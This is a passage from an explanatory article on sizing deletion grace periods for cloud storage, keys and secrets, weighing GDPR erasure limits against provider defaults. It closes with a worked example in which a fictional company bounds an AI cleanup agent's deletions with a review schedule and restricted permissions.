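The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can set a hard limit. Under Article 17, people can in certain circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay. Article 12 gives the organisation a month to tell them what it has done about the request, with up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous. Data that an administrator can restore with one command is hard to describe as erased, so a cautious organisation would finish the purge within the first month. If it needs v days to check a request before it deletes anything, its window can be at most

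W ≤ 28 − v

counting the shortest month. With five days of checking, that leaves 23 days.

*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (EDPB, 2026) describes a coordinated action in which European regulators examined how organisations handle erasure. The EDPB, the board that brings those regulators together, chose the topic because people often use the right to erasure and often complain about how organisations handle it.

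Regulators are more tolerant of backups than of live data, but how tolerant they are varies from place to place. The UK's regulator, the ICO, accepts that erased data may remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on an established schedule. In the meantime, the organisation has to put the data "beyond use" and tell people clearly what will happen to it. Technology Law Dispatch (2012) listed the conditions in the ICO's pre-GDPR guidance. The organisation could not intend to use the data or let any other organisation have it, and it had to keep the data secure and commit to deleting it permanently when that became technically feasible.

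Poland's regulator was stricter in its November 2025 bulletin, according to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*. It told organisations to delete the data from backups too, and to choose backup systems that allow this.

A holding window fits the "beyond use" conditions less well than a backup does, because its purpose is to let somebody use the data again. An organisation could reduce the conflict by restoring erased personal data only if the person it belongs to asks for it back, for example after a hijacker requested the erasure.

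Jisc's *GDPR* (2017), written for UK universities and colleges, argued that a backup needs to last only about as long as the organisation takes to discover that data has been destroyed. The rule for a holding window is nearly the same, but it adds the time needed to respond. By that argument, an organisation whose records show that staff need three weeks to notice a loss has a better legal case for a three-week window than another organisation has for a 90-day window copied from a competitor.

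A provider can also set the delay by working backwards from a deadline. Google Cloud (2018) let each product have its own recovery period, as long as that period fitted within the company's six-month deletion timeline.

### Keys and other secrets

Destroying the key that encrypts data, known as crypto-shredding, makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. A holding window before the key is destroyed delays this. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* therefore recommends long windows where wrongly destroying a key would do more harm, as with production data, and allows shorter ones for test systems or for timely crypto-shredding.

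Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* says that key material can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days after the deletion window ends, although the customer can no longer recover it. The key may therefore exist for up to 75 days after the request with the default 30-day window, and for up to 46 days with the shortest ordinary window, 24 hours. An organisation that uses these keys can't guarantee complete destruction within a month of the request, whatever window it picks.

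Most leaked secrets become safe when they are changed or disabled, before the purge. The owner of a leaked password has to change it wherever it works, and this takes effect immediately. The old password then opens nothing, even if it stays in a holding window for a month. Disabling a compromised key similarly stops its use through the service on the first day. A short window is necessary only when somebody with the right to restore the secret might do so, or a court might order it restored.

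### People who work around the delay

In August 2026, a Railway customer tried six ways to delete a volume that wouldn't disappear (alfer-svg, 2026, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*). An automated reply explained that one of the attempts had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour delay before deletion. The same project held a live production volume with a similar name, which the customer asked Railway not to touch. When volumes in a project have similar names, each repeated attempt is another chance to delete the wrong one.

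*Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes the same mistake and suggests an easy remedy. Railway told the customer that the volume had been deleted, without mentioning the 48-hour delay. If Railway had said that the volume was queued for deletion, the customer would have stopped after the first attempt instead of the fifth.

Another customer understood the delay but couldn't work during it. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, the deleted volume still counted towards the customer's storage limit, so there was no room for a replacement. The customer asked for a way to force the deletion and was told that customers had none. A provider can avoid this pressure by not counting items in the holding window towards the limit, though it then has to pay to store them.

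A deletion delay can also stop customers from reusing a name. On Microsoft's cloud, they can't reuse the name of a deleted key vault, a store for keys and passwords, until the delay ends, which is 90 days by default. Google Cloud lets a new bucket take the name of a deleted one, but the customer then can't restore the old bucket while the new one has that name. This is more convenient for the person deleting, but it adds to the response time if the deletion was a mistake.

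If a share s of deletions bypass the window, and those are as likely to be wrong as the rest, coverage falls to

(1 − s) × G(W)

Suppose users bypass a 90-day window for 10 percent of deletions and a 30-day window for 2 percent. On the same lognormal curve, coverage is 89 percent for the 90-day window and 93 percent for the 30-day window. Nobody seems to have measured how the bypass rate s depends on the window length W, but an organisation can count its own forced purges.

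### The delays that services offer

The table lists the deletion delays of some widely used services. The figures for AWS secrets, which are passwords and similar credentials, come from tecRacer's *Creating an Alarm to Detect Usage of a Pending Deletion KMS Keys*, and those for Google's keys come from Google Cloud's *Key version states*. The others come from the providers' own documents.

| Service | Minimum | Default | Maximum | Stops working at once | Can somebody cut it short? |
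|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway volumes | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours | Yes | No |
| AWS encryption keys | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | Yes, except for disks already attached | Not below 7 days |
| AWS secrets | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | Yes | Yes, with a forced deletion |
| Azure Key Vault (Microsoft) | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days | Yes | Yes, unless purge protection is on |
| Google Cloud keys | 24 hours | 30 days | 120 days | Yes | No |
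| Google Cloud file storage | 7 days, or off | 7 days | 90 days | Yes | Not after the deletion |
| Gmail trash | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Leaves the inbox but stays readable | Yes, by emptying the trash |

The last column matters most against intruders. At Microsoft, anyone with the purge permission can destroy a deleted key before its window ends, unless the customer has turned on purge protection, which is off by default. Microsoft says nobody, including Microsoft, can override this protection once it is on. So the enforced minimum is between 7 and 90 days with purge protection, but zero without it if an intruder gets the purge permission.

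Google Cloud fixes a key's deletion delay when the customer creates the key, and nobody can change it afterwards. An organisation can also require a minimum of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 or 120 days for all its new keys. Another rule requires people to disable a key before they schedule its destruction. If the organisation gives the permissions for these two steps to different people, one hijacked account isn't enough to destroy a key.

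Google's file storage is weaker in this respect. Changing the window doesn't affect files already deleted, but an intruder with permission to edit the setting can turn soft deletion off, wait about 30 seconds for the change to spread, and then delete everything permanently. Soft deletion also can't bring back the files in a deleted project.

AWS's waiting periods can be longer than the table shows. AWS may take up to 24 hours more than the customer chose. If a key has replicas in several regions, the customer has to delete those first, and the primary key's waiting period starts only when the last replica is gone. With the default settings, the two waits total about 60 days. But anyone who can cancel a deletion and schedule a new one can replace a 30-day wait with a seven-day wait.

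Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* includes a simplified version of the program that delays deletions. In that version, if a request doesn't identify the user or the set of changes it belongs to, the program deletes the volume immediately. Here, as with UniSuper's blank field, it would be safer to delay the deletion whenever information is missing.

### Five tests

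The next table compares these windows with the time needed in five situations from earlier sections, allowing one day for the response in each. In four of them, the deletion happens at the worst moment, just after the office closes for a 63-hour weekend or a 256-hour Christmas break, just after an item's turn in a 14-day check cycle, or just after a quarterly job. The fifth, the 31-day discovery, is the Google Music case, in which engineers did not know which songs to rescue until 31 days after the first wrong deletion.

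| Window | Where it applies | Weekend | Christmas | 14-day check | 31-day discovery | Quarterly use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Google Cloud keys (minimum) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 48 hours | Railway volumes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 7 days | Google Cloud file storage (default); AWS keys and secrets, Azure Key Vault (minimum) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
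| 30 days | AWS keys and secrets, Google Cloud keys (default); Gmail trash | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 90 days | Azure Key Vault (default); Google Cloud file storage (maximum) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 120 days | Google Cloud keys (maximum) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

NetApp's default of at least 12 hours fails every test and is too short even for a 15-hour weeknight.

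The 90-day windows fall only two days short in the last test, and only in the worst case. If deletions happen at random moments in the quarter and the response takes one day, a 90-day window is long enough to catch 98 percent of them and a seven-day window 7 percent.

For keys used quarterly, Google Cloud and AWS both advise disabling the key first and waiting for the next use. However, Google Cloud's rule requiring keys to be disabled first sets no minimum time, so someone in a hurry can satisfy it within a minute.

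### Which numbers have a published reason

Microsoft is the only provider in the table that justifies a specific delay by the time it takes to notice and respond. It chose 90 days to give users "sufficient time to notice an accidental secret deletion and respond". This is the right reason, but Microsoft publishes no data on how long users take, so 90 days may be too long or too short.

Google Cloud explains which way to adjust its deletion delay for keys but not why the default is 30 days. According to the *Cloud KMS release notes*, the default for new keys rose from 24 hours to 30 days on 1 February 2024, and the company later extended the change to existing keys unless their owners opted out. The old default failed every test in the table, and the new one passes three. On the lognormal curve, the change would raise coverage from 50 to 95 percent.

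Google Cloud turned soft deletion on by default for file storage because accidental deletions are common. That explains why there is a window, but not why it lasts seven days. In its launch announcement, Google mentions extending the window beyond seven days for very large buckets. This fits the rule that the delay should allow time to respond, since very large restores take days.

AWS justifies its waiting period on the grounds that deleting a key is destructive and potentially dangerous, but it doesn't explain the 7-day or 30-day figure. tecRacer, a cloud consultancy, advises AWS customers to consider how quickly their team responds to alerts (the response time) and how critical the resource is (the loss). This advice relies on an alarm to alert the team, and the 14 days in tecRacer's sample settings are only a placeholder.

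Railway's 48-hour delay has no published explanation either. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains only why Railway extended the window after the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab's account of that incident describes the aim as putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". By that standard 48 hours is short, since a deletion made on Friday evening would become permanent before Monday morning.

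### From measurements to a length

Brackwell, a fictional company, stores X-ray images for dental clinics on Google Cloud. An AI agent cleans up the storage overnight and deletes about 500 folders a year. Brackwell wants to catch 95 percent of the agent's wrong deletions, and starts by measuring what it can.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a deletion is wrong (q) | 0.5% | Five of the agent's last 1,000 deletions |
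| Loss if nobody reverses it (L) | $100,000 | Estimated refunds and repeat X-rays |
| Holding cost per folder (h) | $1 a day | 1,500 GB at $0.02 per GB per month |
| Share caught when staff review the run | 80% | 80 of 100 wrong deletions planted as a test |
| Average gap between uses | 30 days, at random | Access logs, without automated reads |
| Response time (R) | 1 day | Slowest of the recovery drills |
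| Longest closure | 256 hours | Company calendar |
| Time to check an erasure request | 5 days | Records of the request desk, which works through Christmas |

**The length it needs.** People discover the 20 percent of wrong deletions that reviewers miss only when a clinic next opens the folder. For windows long enough to include the review, coverage is

G(W) = 1 − 0.2e^(−(W − 1)/30)

This reaches 95 percent at about 43 days.

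The longest worthwhile delay is about 37 days, the point where the density of that curve, (0.2/30)e^(−(W − 1)/30), equals h/(qL), which is 1/500. This figure is uncertain because the mistake rate q is estimated from only five mistakes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 percent, which would move the answer from 10 days to 63.

Some of the deletions carry out patients' requests for erasure, and Brackwell can't separate these from the rest, so the legal time limit for erasure restricts the delay for all of them. After allowing five days to check a request, the longest possible delay is 23 days. Coverage would then be about 90 percent, which is below Brackwell's target.

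Brackwell therefore has to notice mistakes sooner. It writes a program that runs every Monday at 06:00 and compares the storage with the clinics' own lists of current patients, which the agent can't edit. In the test, the program finds 14 of the 20 planted deletions that the reviewers missed. Running it again finds no more, so Brackwell counts the remaining six as invisible to it. Only 6 percent of wrong deletions now have to wait for the next use, and coverage becomes

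G(W) = 1 − 0.06e^(−(W − 1)/30)

provided the window is long enough for the weekly check. The slowest case comes at Christmas. If the agent deletes a folder just after the check on Monday 21 December 2026, the next check finds the loss on 28 December, when the office is closed. Staff return at 09:00 on 4 January, 14 days and three hours after the deletion. With a day to read the report and a day to respond, the window has to be at least 17 days. The review of the agent's own run fits easily, since even a run on the last evening before the break gets its review within 11 days.

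At 17 days, coverage is 96.5 percent. Another day would cost $1 per folder and save an expected 59 cents, so the cost formula does not justify a longer delay. But the program's success rate is based on only 20 deletions. If the program really finds half of what the reviewers miss, coverage at 17 days is 94 percent.

Brackwell chooses 21 days, which gives about 97 percent coverage if the test results hold and 95 percent if the program finds only half. The four extra days cost about $900 a year after allowing for the losses they prevent. A 21-day window also leaves the purge two days to finish before the legal limit. Storage and expected losses come to about $18,200 a year, compared with $35,500 for a 23-day window without the program, so the weekly check is worth having as long as it costs less than about $17,000 a year to run.

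The agent's account must not be able to change the length of the delay. Brackwell sets a 21-day delay on its buckets from a separate administrator's account and removes the agent's permission to edit the setting or delete the project. It also has an alert for any attempt to do either.

If the weekly check hadn't worked, Brackwell could have kept a separate copy of just the files it couldn't do without. Keeping a full folder for a year costs $360, while keeping 20 GB of contracts and treatment plans from it costs $4.80. The copy has to be stored where the same deletion can't remove it. Railway, for example, warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so it recommends exporting the database separately.

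A separate copy is an easier way around a cost limit than a legal one. If the copy contains a patient's records, the right to erasure applies to it too, and under the Polish regulator's reading Brackwell would have to be able to remove them. Brackwell could encrypt each patient's records in the copy with a different key and destroy that key when the patient asks for erasure. The deletion delay on those keys would have to fit within the same 23 days, so Google's default of 30 days would be too long.
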